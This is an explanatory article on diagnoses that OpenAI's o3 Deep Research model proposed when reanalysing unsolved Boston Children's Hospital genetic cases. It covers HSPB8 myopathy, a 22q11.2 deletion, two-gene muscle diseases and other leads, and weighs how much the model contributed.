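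Ghaoui and colleagues linked *HSPB8* to muscle disease in 2016. They described two families whose members had both muscle and nerve disease, and one of the two variants they found was a frameshift, according to *Neuromuscular Diseases Due to Chaperone Mutations*. Other teams reported more families over the next few years. From then on, an analyst who noticed a frameshift near the end of the gene in a patient with weak muscles had a published precedent for taking it seriously. Boston Children's Hospital lists *HSPB8* among the genes its muscle disease researchers are interested in, though the list is undated.

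A conventional reanalysis could probably have raised *HSPB8* as a candidate during the nine years before the call. Doctors treating the patients in Tedesco and colleagues' paper found the *HSPB8* variants without a language model. They sequenced the exome or genome, looked first at genes for nerve, muscle and heart disease, and classified all three variants as pathogenic. Success was not guaranteed, though, as the American patient had already had two large gene-panel tests, which found six variants of uncertain significance but gave no diagnosis.

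Benton's symptoms would also have made the diagnosis harder. Until 2024, an analyst who looked up *HSPB8* would have read about a disease of adolescents and adults that mostly spared the heart, and could reasonably have moved on to the next candidate gene. The paper with the closest matches to her case appeared on June 4, 2025, weeks or months before Benton got her call. Review and laboratory confirmation came before the call, so the team may well have settled on the gene before that paper came out.

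OpenAI does not say when the center sequenced Benton's DNA or when an analyst last reviewed the results. If the last review was before 2016, new knowledge explains most of the delay. If it was more recent, for example in 2022, the diagnosis would owe more to the model's proposal of a gene that fit only partly.

### What the diagnosis changed

Benton told Anthony that the news felt "very surreal," because neither she nor her family had expected an answer in her lifetime. She said it had brought them clarity and closure, and added, "At the very least it's nice to have a name." The diagnosis also put her in touch with other people who have the condition.

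The diagnosis did not bring a treatment, because no drug cures *HSPB8* myopathy or slows it down. Beggs told the panel that care for neuromuscular disease is still largely supportive, such as surgery to straighten a badly curved spine. None of the public accounts describes any change in Benton's care. Rashed and colleagues recommend that people with this myopathy have regular breathing checks and screening for heart disease. That could be a valuable warning for a child who has just developed weak ankles, but Benton had already had both complications by the age of 13.

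Her future is also hard to predict from the diagnosis. Cure MFM13, a patient charity, reports only about 60 published cases. Anthony applies this figure to myofibrillar myopathy as a whole, but it almost certainly covers only type 13, the form caused by *HSPB8* and the one the charity is named after. Very few of those cases began in childhood. Doctors usually describe the disease as slowly progressive, so Benton's plateau is encouraging, but there are too few patients like her to show how long it might last.

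*HSPB8* myopathy is dominant, so each child of an affected person has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. The variant can come from a parent or arise as a new mutation, and OpenAI does not say which happened in Benton's case.

Treatment research has not got far beyond cells and mice. Several compounds, including the gout drug colchicine, raise the amount of HSPB8 in cultured cells. Researchers partly silenced the gene in mice with the nerve disease to reduce the faulty protein, but the mice did not improve. Rashed and colleagues warn that it will be hard to tell whether any future drug works because there are so few patients and they differ so much. Rare Revolution Magazine reports that Cure MFM13 runs a worldwide patient registry. A confirmed genetic diagnosis makes it much easier for researchers to find possible trial participants.

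Benton was surprised to learn that AI had played a part. She told NBC News that she is generally not much in favor of it, but it "does have its advantages" when it can lead to breakthroughs like this one. She told Anthony that it is a useful tool for researchers working on complicated cases and that people should be "very cautious" with it. She also wants medicine to keep its "human touch," so that patients feel somebody cares about them, listens to them and sees them as more than a condition.

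## A missing piece of chromosome 22 in a young patient with psychosis

One of the two diagnoses in the early psychosis cohort was a deletion that did not appear in the model's input. The patient, whom OpenAI describes only as a child, had heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. The model found a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22 and proposed that a piece of the chromosome's long arm was missing, at 22q11.2. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

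### How a missing segment can show up in a variant table

Software lines up the short pieces of sequenced DNA, called reads, against the reference genome. At most positions, about half the reads come from the mother's copy of the chromosome and half from the father's. If 30 reads normally cover a position and one copy is missing, only about 15 are left.

The software is normally set up for two copies. When all 15 reads show the same variant letter, it records two identical copies of the variant, but with less confidence than usual. If the person had two different letters there, the chance of every read showing the variant would be about 1 in 33,000 with 15 reads, compared with about one in a billion with 30. Exome sequencing produces few reads at some positions. Where ten reads fall to five, the chance rises to 1 in 32, and the software gives calls like these a low quality score.

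A deletion can leave other traces too. The patient won't have two different letters at any position in the missing segment, because there is only one copy to read. The patient's results may also be inconsistent with the parents'. If the father has two As at some position and the mother has two Gs, their child should have one of each, but a child missing the mother's segment will show only A. Most cases in the study included both parents' data, so the model may have had this clue too, but OpenAI mentions only the low-quality calls.

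The pattern would have been easy to overlook. The usual 22q11.2 deletion covers about 0.1% of the genome and 0.25% of its genes. If variants were spread evenly, a table of 10,000 would have only about 10 to 25 rows from that segment. Poor readings also have more ordinary causes, such as repetitive DNA that is hard to align, and an analyst would normally treat them as a reason to distrust a variant.

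### From the pattern to the diagnosis

The patient's symptoms made a deletion much more likely. A heart defect, a weak immune system, delayed development and psychosis each have many possible causes, but together they are typical of a 22q11.2 deletion. The low-quality readings were weak evidence on their own, but they were in the region where this deletion occurs. Combined with the symptoms, they were enough to justify a test.

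OpenAI has not published the model's reasoning for this case, so it is unclear which clue the model used first. It may have started with the odd readings and worked back to a possible cause, or it may equally have recognized the syndrome from the symptoms and then checked chromosome 22 for support. If it started with the symptoms, its success would owe more to knowledge of a well-known syndrome than to skill at interpreting data quality.

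Genome sequencing is a good way to check a proposed deletion because it covers the chromosome fairly evenly. A deletion appears as a long stretch with half the usual number of reads and a clear edge at each end. The patient needed follow-up genome sequencing, which suggests that the original data came from an exome, though OpenAI does not confirm this. The follow-up also suggests that this was one of the 11 new diagnoses, since a clinic that had already found the deletion would have had its own test result.

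OpenAI links the deletion to DiGeorge syndrome, an older name that many families and doctors still use. According to *22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome, Oral-Maxillo-Facial Manifestations and Cognitive Functioning*, current practice is to call the condition 22q11.2 deletion syndrome once a test confirms the deletion, and to use "DiGeorge syndrome" only for people who have the same features without a known deletion.

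### 22q11.2 deletion syndrome

The syndrome is the most common disorder in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing. In *Updated clinical practice recommendations for managing children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues (2023) estimate that it occurs in 1 in 2,148 live births. Older estimates are nearer 1 in 4,000.

The deletion keeps arising in unrelated families because this region of the chromosome contains several long, nearly identical stretches of DNA. While an egg or sperm is forming, matching chromosomes line up and exchange pieces. Sometimes the wrong stretches pair with each other, and the segment between them can drop out. In 85–90% of patients, the missing segment is about 2.5 to 3 million bases long and contains about 50 protein-coding genes. About 90% of deletions are new in the patient (de novo), and the rest are inherited from a parent.

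One of the lost genes, *TBX1*, helps form several structures in the embryo's neck and chest. These include the large vessels leaving the heart; the thymus, where immune cells called T cells mature; and the parathyroid glands, which control calcium levels. This is why such different problems occur together. Severity varies widely, even though most patients have lost the same genes.

About 25–30% of people with the deletion develop a psychotic disorder, which can cause hallucinations or delusions. Their risk of schizophrenia is more than 20 times that of the general population. These figures come largely from people whose doctors had a reason to test them, so the risk for everyone with the deletion is probably somewhat lower. The psychosis usually begins in late adolescence or early adulthood, so the Boston patient became ill early even for someone with the deletion.

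### What the diagnosis normally changes

None of the public accounts reports what the diagnosis changed for this patient. For children with the syndrome in general, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues recommend a long list of checks, including these:

| Area | How often children have problems | Recommended checks |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | About two-thirds are born with a defect | Ultrasound and electrocardiogram (ECG) at diagnosis; later checks for abnormal rhythms and a widened aorta, even in children with no known defect |
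| Calcium | About 60% have low levels at some point | Blood tests at least once a year and at times of stress, such as surgery or acute illness |
| Immune system | About 80% have too few T cells in infancy; counts usually approach normal later | Immune cells, antibody levels and responses to vaccines; T cells before any live vaccine |
| Thyroid | 10–20% | Blood tests every one to two years |
| Palate | About two-thirds | Examination by a cleft-palate team and a speech specialist |
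| Kidneys and urinary tract | About 15% | Ultrasound at diagnosis |

Some of these checks are especially relevant to a patient with psychosis. Low calcium can cause fatigue, irritability and seizures, and doctors could mistake the first two for part of the psychiatric illness. Low calcium can also disturb the heart's rhythm, as can some antipsychotic drugs, so Óskarsdóttir and colleagues advise regular ECGs for patients who have low calcium or take psychiatric medicines. Treating low calcium also requires care, because too much calcium can damage the kidneys.

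No approved drug targets the deletion, so psychiatrists generally treat the psychosis with standard antipsychotics and watch more closely for side effects. Clozapine, for example, can cause seizures, to which these patients are already prone. For children who have not developed psychosis, the guideline recommends regular psychiatric assessments and a referral to a specialist if their thinking, emotions or behavior change. It also notes that mild psychotic symptoms may pass.

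The guideline recommends testing both parents, even if they seem healthy, because a parent can have the deletion with only mild effects. That parent may need care too, and each further child has a 50% chance of inheriting the deletion. If neither parent has it, the risk for another child is small but slightly above average, since a few of a parent's egg or sperm cells may still carry it. The patient's children would each have a 50% chance of inheriting the deletion.

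The guideline also suggests sequencing the remaining copy of the segment when a patient has features that the deletion does not normally cause. If that copy contains a damaged gene, the patient has no working copy of the gene and can develop a recessive disease in addition to the syndrome.

Most of this advice rests on expert consensus. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues found more than 2,300 relevant reports but few randomized trials, and decided not to grade the individual recommendations. Doctors already knew about the Boston patient's heart problem, so the parents' tests and the calcium checks are more likely to have been new than a visit to a cardiologist. If the patient is now an adult, the companion guideline, *Updated clinical practice recommendations for managing adults with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* (2023), would apply instead.

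### Why earlier tests could have missed it

Several standard tests can detect this deletion. A chromosomal microarray measures the amount of DNA at many thousands of points across the genome and shows where a piece is missing or duplicated. Two older tests, FISH and MLPA, check specific places, so a doctor has to suspect the syndrome before ordering them. An ordinary karyotype, a picture of the chromosomes under a microscope, usually misses the deletion because it is too small to see.

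*Prenatal Screening and Diagnostic Considerations for 22q11.2 Microdeletions* describes 22q11.2 deletion syndrome as under-recognized despite nearly 30 years of widely available testing, partly because it affects so many parts of the body and varies so much in severity. A cardiologist, an immunologist and a psychiatrist may each treat one problem without anyone recognizing that the problems share a cause. Delays in diagnosis are most common in patients without a serious heart defect.

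Exome sequencing can miss a deletion and give false reassurance. *Infantile 22q11.2 deletion syndrome with secondary monogenic variants* (Abadi, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a girl with heart defects, dangerously low calcium and repeated severe infections. Her exome results, which came when she was ten months old, missed the 22q11.2 deletion but included a damaging variant in *TTN* that could explain her weak heart muscle. Because the variant could not account for her low calcium or facial features, her doctors ordered a FISH test, which found the deletion when she was 12 months old. An exome covers scattered pieces of the genome, so it is hard to tell a missing segment from uneven coverage. Abadi and colleagues cite a sensitivity below about 60% for exome sequencing in detecting deletions and duplications.

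This probably explains how sequencing could have missed the Boston patient's deletion, but not why nobody had found it with a microarray. Doctors have long used microarrays as a first test for children with developmental disabilities or birth defects, and this patient apparently had both. OpenAI does not say whether the patient had a microarray. An old result could also have been missing from the research file, as happened with other diagnoses in the study.

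### How common such deletions are in early-onset psychosis

Psychiatrists have had less reason to order the test. Researchers at Boston Children's reported in *Similar Rates of Deleterious Copy Number Variants in Early-Onset Psychosis* that there were no guidelines for genetic screening of children or adults with psychotic disorders. They used microarrays to test 137 young people whose psychosis began before age 18, at an average age of just under ten.

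The researchers looked for 47 deletions, duplications and disrupted genes that earlier studies had linked to psychiatric or developmental conditions. Geneticists call deletions and duplications copy number variants.

| Group | People tested | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Early-onset psychosis | 137 | 11 (8.0%) |
| Autism | 5,540 | 193 (3.5%) |
| General population | 16,504 | 273 (1.6%) |

The 22q11.2 deletion, a deletion on chromosome 16 and a duplication on chromosome 1 were each significantly more common in the psychosis group than in the general population. The variant may not have caused every carrier's psychosis, because about two of the 137 people in the group would be expected to carry one at the general population's rate. The difference in carrier rates between the psychosis and autism groups is also less certain than it seems, because a third of the psychosis group had autism too.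 Among those without autism, 6 of 90 were carriers, and the difference from the autism group could have been due to chance.

The team then scored every deletion and duplication that met its size and quality criteria, including ones too rare to study individually. Each lost or duplicated gene added to a person's score, and genes that people can rarely lose without harm added the most. The average deletion score was 1.39 in the psychosis group and 0.23 in the general population. The psychosis and autism groups did not differ significantly. Since pediatric guidelines already recommend genetic testing for children with autism, the researchers argued that every child or adolescent with a psychotic disorder should have a microarray too.

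The o3 result fits that argument. At a carrier rate of 8%, about one carrier would be expected among the study's 15 untested patients, so finding one is not surprising. Giving every such patient a microarray would very likely have found this deletion without a language model. The team has not said publicly how it chose the 15, but they may have come from the hospital's wider research program on early-onset psychosis. Catherine Brownstein helps lead that program, which has enrolled 134 patients, according to Boston Children's Hospital.

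### Whether the model could find other deletions

It is impressive that a general-purpose model found a deletion from a table that was not designed to show one. But the team did not systematically evaluate structural variants, so nobody knows how many deletions the model missed in the other cases, or how often it proposed one that was not there.

This was also a favorable case for the model because the syndrome is common for a rare disease, researchers have written thousands of papers about it, and the patient had problems in several of the typical areas. The model would have far less evidence if a deletion were known from 20 patients and the child's only symptom were delayed speech. The pattern is also lost if a laboratory removes low-quality calls before making its table.

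A proper test would use patients with many different known deletions, leave those deletions out of the tables, and include patients who have equally poor readings but no deletion. The researchers could then count the deletions the model found and its false alarms.

Hospitals can also search the original sequencing data more directly, using specialized software that detects unusual read counts. *Genetic testing for diagnosing neurodevelopmental disorders and epilepsy* suggests running this software on old cases if the first analysis did not include it. *Diagnostic Yield of Comprehensive Reanalysis After Nondiagnostic Short-Read Genome Sequencing in Infants* reports new diagnoses in 9 of 176 unexplained epilepsy cases, including two from structural variants found with improved software. *Genomic Reanalysis of Neurodevelopmental Disorders With and Without Epilepsy* reports five new diagnoses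 in 175 patients, to which separate testing for deletions and duplications contributed. The model may be most useful for flagging patients who never had such a search, so that someone can order one.

### The second psychosis diagnosis

Neither OpenAI nor NBC News names the gene or condition behind the other diagnosis in this cohort. That diagnosis could also be one of the seven rediscoveries.

The Boston group has also linked early-onset psychosis to rare variants in *GRIN2A*, a gene for part of a receptor that brain cells use to communicate. *GRIN2A* is therefore a conceivable answer, but nothing published connects it to this patient. The cohort's yield, which has a very wide confidence interval, is thus based on two diagnoses, only one of which outsiders can examine.

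## Muscle disease with two genes involved or unexpected symptoms

o3 Deep Research was prompted to find a single gene that could explain each patient's illness, but according to OpenAI, it sometimes named two because together they explained the symptoms better. It named *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* for one patient, and *TTN* and *SRPK3* for another. A third patient had a damaging variant in *CDK13*, but the symptoms did not quite match the disease associated with that gene. An analyst looking for one well-matched gene per patient could easily have missed or misread all three cases.

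### Two diseases, or one disease that needs two genes

Some patients have two separate genetic diseases, which together produce a confusing mixture of symptoms. A digenic disease, by contrast, is a single disease that occurs only when a person has harmful variants in two particular genes. A relative with just one of the variants does not get it. Töpf, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Digenic inheritance involving a muscle-specific protein kinase and the giant titin protein*, note that researchers have described only a handful of digenic neuromuscular diseases, mostly in single cases.

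A variant in a second gene may also make an existing disease worse. In *A de novo TNNI3K variant aggravates the pathogenicity of DMD-associated early-onset cardiomyopathy*, Qie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, early heart disease and a de novo variant in another gene, *TNNI3K*. They argue that the second variant made the heart disease worse. But Duchenne dystrophy often damages the heart by itself, so one patient is weak evidence for this.

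OpenAI calls the *TTN* and *SRPK3* case digenic. The patient with *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* variants more likely has two separate diseases, because the two genes help explain different symptoms.

### *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*

*LAMA2* holds the instructions for part of a protein that anchors muscle fibers to the tissue around them. Without this support, the fibers break down. The disease is recessive.

In the severe form, babies are weak and floppy, and many never learn to walk. They can have trouble feeding and breathing, and their spines often curve as they grow. About a third have seizures, according to the National Library of Medicine's *LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy*. People with the milder form develop symptoms in childhood or later and can usually walk. Muscular Dystrophy UK, a patient charity, says there is no specific treatment or cure, so doctors watch for complications and treat them.

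*LAMA2* disease does not normally explain a learning disability. GeneReviews, an online reference for clinicians, describes intellect as usually normal even in the early-onset form. A variant in *FOXP1* could explain the disability. The gene's protein controls the activity of other genes in the developing brain, and one damaged copy of the gene can cause intellectual disability, delayed speech and autistic traits. The variant is usually new in the child rather than inherited. Care consists mainly of speech therapy, help at school and support with behavior. The disability is lifelong but does not normally get steadily worse, as a muscle disease can.

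Either disease could hide the other. Children with *FOXP1* variants often have low muscle tone and walk late, so a doctor who knew only about *FOXP1* might not look for a muscle disease. Speech problems are also hard to interpret, since *LAMA2* disease may make speech unclear through weak facial muscles and an enlarged tongue, while a *FOXP1* variant may cause trouble with language itself. A child with both diseases may need help with both speech and language, and a therapist who knew about only one disease might wonder why the treatment was not working.

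OpenAI does not say how severe this patient's muscle disease was or whether both copies of *LAMA2* were damaged. A person with only one damaged copy is normally a healthy carrier of the disease.

### *TTN* and *SRPK3*

*TTN* is the gene for titin, the largest known protein. Titin spans half of each small unit in a muscle thread and acts as a spring, according to *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders*. Variants in *TTN* can cause disease in the skeletal muscles, the heart or both. About 1% of people have a protein-shortening variant in one of their two copies of the gene, but this alone does not normally weaken the skeletal muscles.

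*SRPK3* is on the X chromosome, so a boy has only one copy. The gene codes for an enzyme, found mainly in muscle, that helps control how cells edit RNA, the working copy of a gene's instructions.

Töpf and colleagues at first suspected that *SRPK3* caused muscle disease by itself, because mice without the gene have abnormal muscles. They found damaging *SRPK3* variants in five of 1,170 males with neuromuscular disease and, with help from other centers, collected 33 patients from 25 families. However, nine healthy male relatives had the same *SRPK3* variants. In two large families, some members had a weakened, enlarged heart caused by a *TTN* variant, and the muscle disease appeared only in people who had both that variant and the one in *SRPK3*. That led the researchers to check the other families, and they found a *TTN* variant in every one.

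This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In 21 of the 25 families, the *TTN* variant was a type that cuts the protein short. About 1% of the population carries such a variant, so we would expect to find one in at most one of the 25 families by chance. The other four families are weaker evidence because they had only missense variants in *TTN*, which are common and hard to interpret.

The researchers also found six men in a population database who had a seriously damaged *SRPK3* gene. None of them had a shortened *TTN* copy, but at a rate of 1%, none would be expected among six men. The six were healthy controls, which suggests that a man can lose *SRPK3* without becoming ill.

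Zebrafish experiments supported the theory. Fish with one faulty titin gene looked normal, and fish without *srpk3* had only slight muscle damage, but fish with both defects had severe damage. One healthy *TTN* copy probably makes enough titin on its own. When SRPK3 is missing too, the cell may edit the RNA from the healthy copy incorrectly and make too little full-length titin. In cultured cells, SRPK3 modified a protein that controls this editing.

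#### Why older analyses would have missed it

The paper appeared on March 1, 2024. Before then, an analyst could have seen both variants in the table but would have had no published reason to connect them. *SRPK3* was not an established cause of muscle disease, and the *TTN* variant would have looked harmless if a healthy parent also had it. Even a careful search of the medical literature in 2020 would not have found this diagnosis.

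After that date, an analyst could have found it without a language model. Alan Beggs of the Manton Center co-wrote the paper, so the center already knew about the disease. Töpf and colleagues also recommended checking *SRPK3* in patients with an unexplained muscle disease and a shortened *TTN* copy, which would be quick to do in a well-organized archive. The Institut de Myologie's *A new case of myopathy secondary to digenismus* summarizes a December 2024 report of two brothers, aged 6 and 10, whose exomes showed the same combination of genes. OpenAI describes the Boston patient's digenic explanation as "previously unrecognized," but this can only mean unrecognized in this patient.

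#### What patients can expect

The disease usually begins in early childhood and gets worse slowly. It mainly weakens the trunk, hips and thighs. The patients in the 2024 paper were 32 years old on average, and all but four could still walk when doctors last examined them. Fourteen of the 33 had breathing problems, and four of those needed a ventilator at night. Three had heart muscle disease, which their *TTN* variants alone could explain.

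*Early Clinical, Imaging, and Pathological Characteristics of SRPK3/TTN-Digenic Myopathy* (Orbach, Donkervoort and colleagues, 2026) describes eight boys and young men aged 5 to 19. Five had moved less than usual in the womb, and all eight had weak muscles by 15 months. Six learned to walk between the ages of 18 months and four years, and three could run.

Breathing can get much worse even in someone who can walk. *Digenic SRPK3-TTN related myopathy*, an earlier conference poster by Orbach, Donkervoort and colleagues, describes a patient who could blow out 57% of the expected amount of air at age 9 and only 29% at 19. Regular breathing tests are therefore sensible. No treatment corrects the underlying defect.

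Beggs is also an author of the 2026 paper, and seven of its eight patients were new. The Boston patient could be one of those seven, but neither OpenAI nor the paper's abstract makes that connection.

Doctors also have to rule out a second damaged copy of *TTN*, because two damaged copies can cause a similar disease without *SRPK3* being involved. Orbach and colleagues found that the two diseases look alike on muscle scans and biopsies. Sequencing can also miss the second variant. *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-year-old man with muscle disease whose research exome had missed a *TTN* deletion about 119,000 bases long.

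### *CDK13* and a patient who did not fit

*CDK13* holds the instructions for an enzyme that helps cells copy genes into RNA. Researchers linked it to a developmental disorder in 2016. Children with the disorder have delayed development or intellectual disability, often with distinctive facial features, and some are born with a heart defect. Most have a de novo variant. Doctors normally check the heart, watch for seizures and feeding problems, and arrange developmental therapy and help at school. The outlook depends largely on the heart defect and the degree of disability.

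The Boston patient was in the neuromuscular cohort, so muscle weakness was probably prominent, although OpenAI does not say which symptoms did not match. The team suggested a possible phenotype expansion, as it did for Kyra Benton's *HSPB8* variant.

One other possible explanation is that the patient had a fairly typical *CDK13* case that doctors had classified as a muscle disease. Low muscle tone is common in children with *CDK13* variants, and in a young child it is easy to confuse with weakness. In Park and colleagues' Korean study, too, a patient received a *CDK13* diagnosis only after doctors reconsidered the symptoms.

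The patient could also have a second disease that nobody has found. Speaking generally on OpenAI's panel, Catherine Brownstein said that when one gene explains only some of a patient's symptoms, it could be a phenotype expansion, "but maybe there's actually a second thing going on." For example, if the team had stopped at *FOXP1* in the *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* patient, the muscle disease might have looked like a new feature of *FOXP1* syndrome.

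The case for a phenotype expansion would be much stronger if several unrelated people with *CDK13* variants had the same kind of weakness and careful searches found no other cause. For this patient, the search for another cause should include repeat expansions and large rearrangements.

### Whether these findings are among the 18 diagnoses

OpenAI does not say that physicians confirmed any of the three findings, and none of the five genes appears in the study's abstract, as posted by Najeeb. The three findings and Benton's could be the four neuromuscular diagnoses, but there is little evidence for that beyond the matching number.

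| Finding | Cohort | Reason to think it was confirmed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* | Not stated | OpenAI discusses it beside the confirmed chromosome 22 deletion | The patient could belong to the neurodevelopmental cohort; only one of the two genes may have met the standard |
| *TTN* and *SRPK3* | Not stated | Same, and the combination is an established cause of disease | The ACMG/AMP rules are meant for single-gene diseases and are awkward to apply here |
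| *CDK13* | Neuromuscular | OpenAI discusses it together with *HSPB8*, a confirmed diagnosis | OpenAI calls the variant "damaging," which is not one of the ACMG/AMP classes |

The two-gene findings more likely came from the unsolved cases, since OpenAI presents both among those results. They could conceivably have come from the solved test cases, one of which turned out to involve two conditions, though Brownstein did not name the genes.

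Another Manton Center paper, by Brownstein and colleagues, includes a 19-year-old man with nerve damage, liver disease, swelling and several other problems. He had a de novo variant in *NOTCH3*, a gene known mainly for an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels, but that disease did not fit his symptoms. The researchers later decided the variant might explain part of his illness, but they still counted his case as unsolved. If the o3 team was equally strict, the *CDK13* finding would need to be more than a possible partial explanation to count as a diagnosis.

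### What a second gene changes for a family

An incomplete diagnosis can give parents the wrong odds for their next child. Suppose a child inherits a *LAMA2* variant from each parent and also has a de novo *FOXP1* variant. If doctors find only *FOXP1*, they will tell the parents that the risk for another child is about 1%, when the risk of the muscle disease is 25%. If they find only *LAMA2*, they will get that risk right, but the parents may expect another child with the muscle disease to have the same learning disability, which is unlikely.

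The numbers also change with *TTN* and *SRPK3*. In the families that Töpf and colleagues tested, the *SRPK3* variant always came from an unaffected mother. The table is for families in which the mother carries that variant and one parent has the *TTN* variant. If doctors wrongly assumed that both copies of *TTN* were damaged, they would give the parents the numbers in the middle row.

| Explanation the parents receive | Risk for each son | Risk for each daughter |
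|---|---|---|
| *SRPK3* alone | 50% | Low |
| Two damaged copies of *TTN* | 25% | 25% |
| *SRPK3* and *TTN* together | 25% | Low; mild disease is possible |

A son has a 50% chance of inheriting each variant, and so a 25% chance of inheriting both. A daughter has the same chance of inheriting both, but her second X chromosome usually protects her. Two sisters in the study had mild disease, probably because many of their cells had switched off the X chromosome with the healthy *SRPK3* copy. Testing embryos only for the *SRPK3* variant would wrongly flag half of the male embryos that carried it.

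A *TTN* variant can weaken the heart by itself, even in relatives who don't have the muscle disease. Doctors might recommend heart checks for anyone who carries the variant, especially if the family has a history of heart muscle disease. But carriers are far from certain to become ill. In the two families that gave Töpf and colleagues their clue, five carriers aged 38 to 52 had no heart symptoms.

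A doctor who accepted *CDK13* disorder as the whole explanation for this patient's symptoms might stop testing the patient's strength and breathing too soon, because the disorder is not known as a progressive muscle disease. Those tests should continue until someone explains the muscle symptoms.

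## The ten neurodevelopmental diagnoses and a lead that was not counted

Ten of the 18 diagnoses were among the 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, but no specific gene or condition has been publicly reported for any of the ten. The patient with *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* variants may have received one of these diagnoses.

Neurodevelopmental conditions include intellectual disability, autism and delayed speech, and often occur with epilepsy. Researchers have linked well over a thousand genes to them, so the ten children could easily have ten different diseases. A few of these genetic diseases respond to a particular diet or drug, but most have no treatment aimed at the cause.

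The totals do allow one deduction. Even if all seven rediscoveries were in this group, at least three of the ten were new.

### Why an old file can contain a new answer

The simplest answers Catherine Brownstein described on OpenAI's panel depended on a link between gene and symptoms that researchers found only after the case arrived. Suppose a laboratory sequences a child in 2012 and records a de novo variant in a gene not yet linked to any disease, so the analyst has no grounds for calling it the cause. In 2016, a research group finds variants in the same gene in a dozen unrelated children with similar symptoms. Another laboratory then finds the child's exact variant in one of its own patients and submits it to ClinVar as pathogenic. After that, anyone who compares the 2012 file with ClinVar can find the likely answer in minutes.

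The child's DNA and file have not changed, but a genetic test that is negative now "might not be negative in the future," as Brownstein told Anthony. The family will hear nothing unless somebody looks at the file again, which is why OpenAI describes reanalysis as partly "a maintenance problem."

A variant is easier to interpret when ClinVar already lists that exact variant. Many de novo variants have been found in only one family, so the reviewer has to rely on similar variants in the same gene and on how well the child's symptoms fit the disorder linked to that gene.

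Boston Children's Hospital's *New genetic test yields answer after family’s 10-year search* describes a girl named Lilly, who was not part of the o3 study as far as anyone has said. Her family searched for a decade before doctors found a variant in *SETD5*. Researchers had discovered the resulting condition only five years earlier, so no laboratory could have diagnosed it for roughly the first half of the search. After that, anyone who ran the right test and knew about the new condition could have made the diagnosis.

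Probably only some of the ten Boston diagnoses depended on a newly discovered disease. At the rates in the Korean study and Microsoft's Talos project, two or three would have.

### *RNU4-2*: a worked example from another study

The Manton Center has published a case of this kind, with dates, from a separate study. Brownstein and colleagues met weekly for a year to discuss six families whose earlier tests had found no answer. They combined several kinds of sequencing, used a gene-ranking tool from the testing company GeneDx, and solved three of the six cases.

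One of the diagnosed patients was a 29-year-old man with severe developmental delay. He does not speak, and he began walking at age seven. He also has an unusually small head, poor sight, hearing loss in both ears and chronic kidney disease.

| Year | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Chromosomal microarray | Negative |
| 2009 | Test for fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability | Negative |
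| 2017 | Exome sequencing of the patient and both parents | Negative |
| 2024 | Researchers elsewhere reported that variants in *RNU4-2* cause intellectual disability | A diagnosis became possible |
| 2024 | The Manton team ranked genes by how well they fit his symptoms, using a gene list from August 2023 | *RNU4-2* was not on the list |
| 2025 | The team repeated the ranking with a newer list | *RNU4-2* ranked above about 91% of genes |

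The cause was a single extra letter in *RNU4-2*. Most disease genes hold the instructions for a protein, but this one produces a small RNA molecule that helps cells edit the RNA copies of other genes. The same extra letter has arisen independently in many people, so once researchers had linked it to intellectual disability, his diagnosis was clear. The team found it by reanalyzing genome data it already had.

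Before that, his variant in a different gene, *UBA6*, would have been a tempting candidate because it is de novo and does not appear in population databases. But software predicted that it would probably not have a major effect on how cells edit the gene's RNA, and GeneDx had no record of a patient with a *UBA6* diagnosis. An analyst working before 2024 could have spent a long time on this variant, with no way of knowing that the real cause was elsewhere in the same data.

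Because *RNU4-2* does not code for a protein, his 2017 exome would probably have missed the extra letter even if everyone had known what it meant. The 2023 gene list had a similar gap because it contained only genes that produce messenger RNA, which carries instructions for proteins. The 2025 list added 41 non-coding genes chosen by GeneDx's clinical team.

The ranking would not have solved the case by itself either. The gene was in the top 8.9% of 19,260, so about 1,700 genes fit his symptoms at least as well. It ranked low partly because the disease was so new, with only one earlier case on record at GeneDx. The strongest evidence was that he had exactly the same variant as other patients.

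It is unclear whether the o3 workflow could have made this diagnosis. A variant in *RNU4-2* has no predicted effect on a protein, so the filter might have removed it before the model received the table.

### How much evidence a diagnosis needs

Two brothers in the same study, aged 52 and 48, show how strict the center can be about what it counts. Both have intellectual disability and an eye disease that has gradually damaged their sight. Doctors examined their chromosomes in 1978, tested them for fragile X syndrome in 1992 and sequenced their exomes in 2020, all without finding a cause. Long-read sequencing then showed that both were missing 1,324 letters of DNA inside *ZEB2*, a gene known to cause the developmental disorder Mowat–Wilson syndrome. Brownstein and colleagues later found the same deletion in the brothers' older genome data, where nobody had noticed it.

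The team recorded *ZEB2* only as a strong candidate, although the gene was well established, the deletion was real, and several of the brothers' features fit the syndrome. The brothers were not typical cases, and no RNA test had confirmed that the deletion disrupted the gene.

Another family in the study shows that the team was right to be careful. Two sisters who had died as newborns with severe heart disease both had a pair of variants in *NARS2*. Software predicted that one variant might disrupt how cells edit the gene's RNA, but RNA from the younger sister's heart muscle showed no such effect. That result does not rule the gene out, because the effect might occur in other tissues, but it kept the case from counting as solved.

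### *S1PR1* and vitiligo

The best-known lead from the neurodevelopmental cohort had much less evidence to support it than either of these candidates. It came from one of the Manton Center's oldest cases, which Brownstein remembered on OpenAI's panel as number 151 of what are now about 3,100. Her team had examined the case several times without success.

The patient had vitiligo, in which the immune system attacks the cells that make pigment and patches of skin lose their color. The patient also had transposition of the great vessels, a birth defect in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are switched, and pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). None of these is a neurodevelopmental condition, so the patient presumably had other symptoms that nobody has described publicly.

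The model proposed a deletion in *S1PR1* that removes 11 amino acids from the protein. Brownstein's first reaction was "What? No." But the model had found a paper, from about 2000 by her recollection, that recommended taking the gene seriously as a possible cause of vitiligo. It had also pieced together a pathway from several other papers. She said people tire after about four pages of search results, while this search had gone to page 30. She later told Spichak the finding had left her "speechless."

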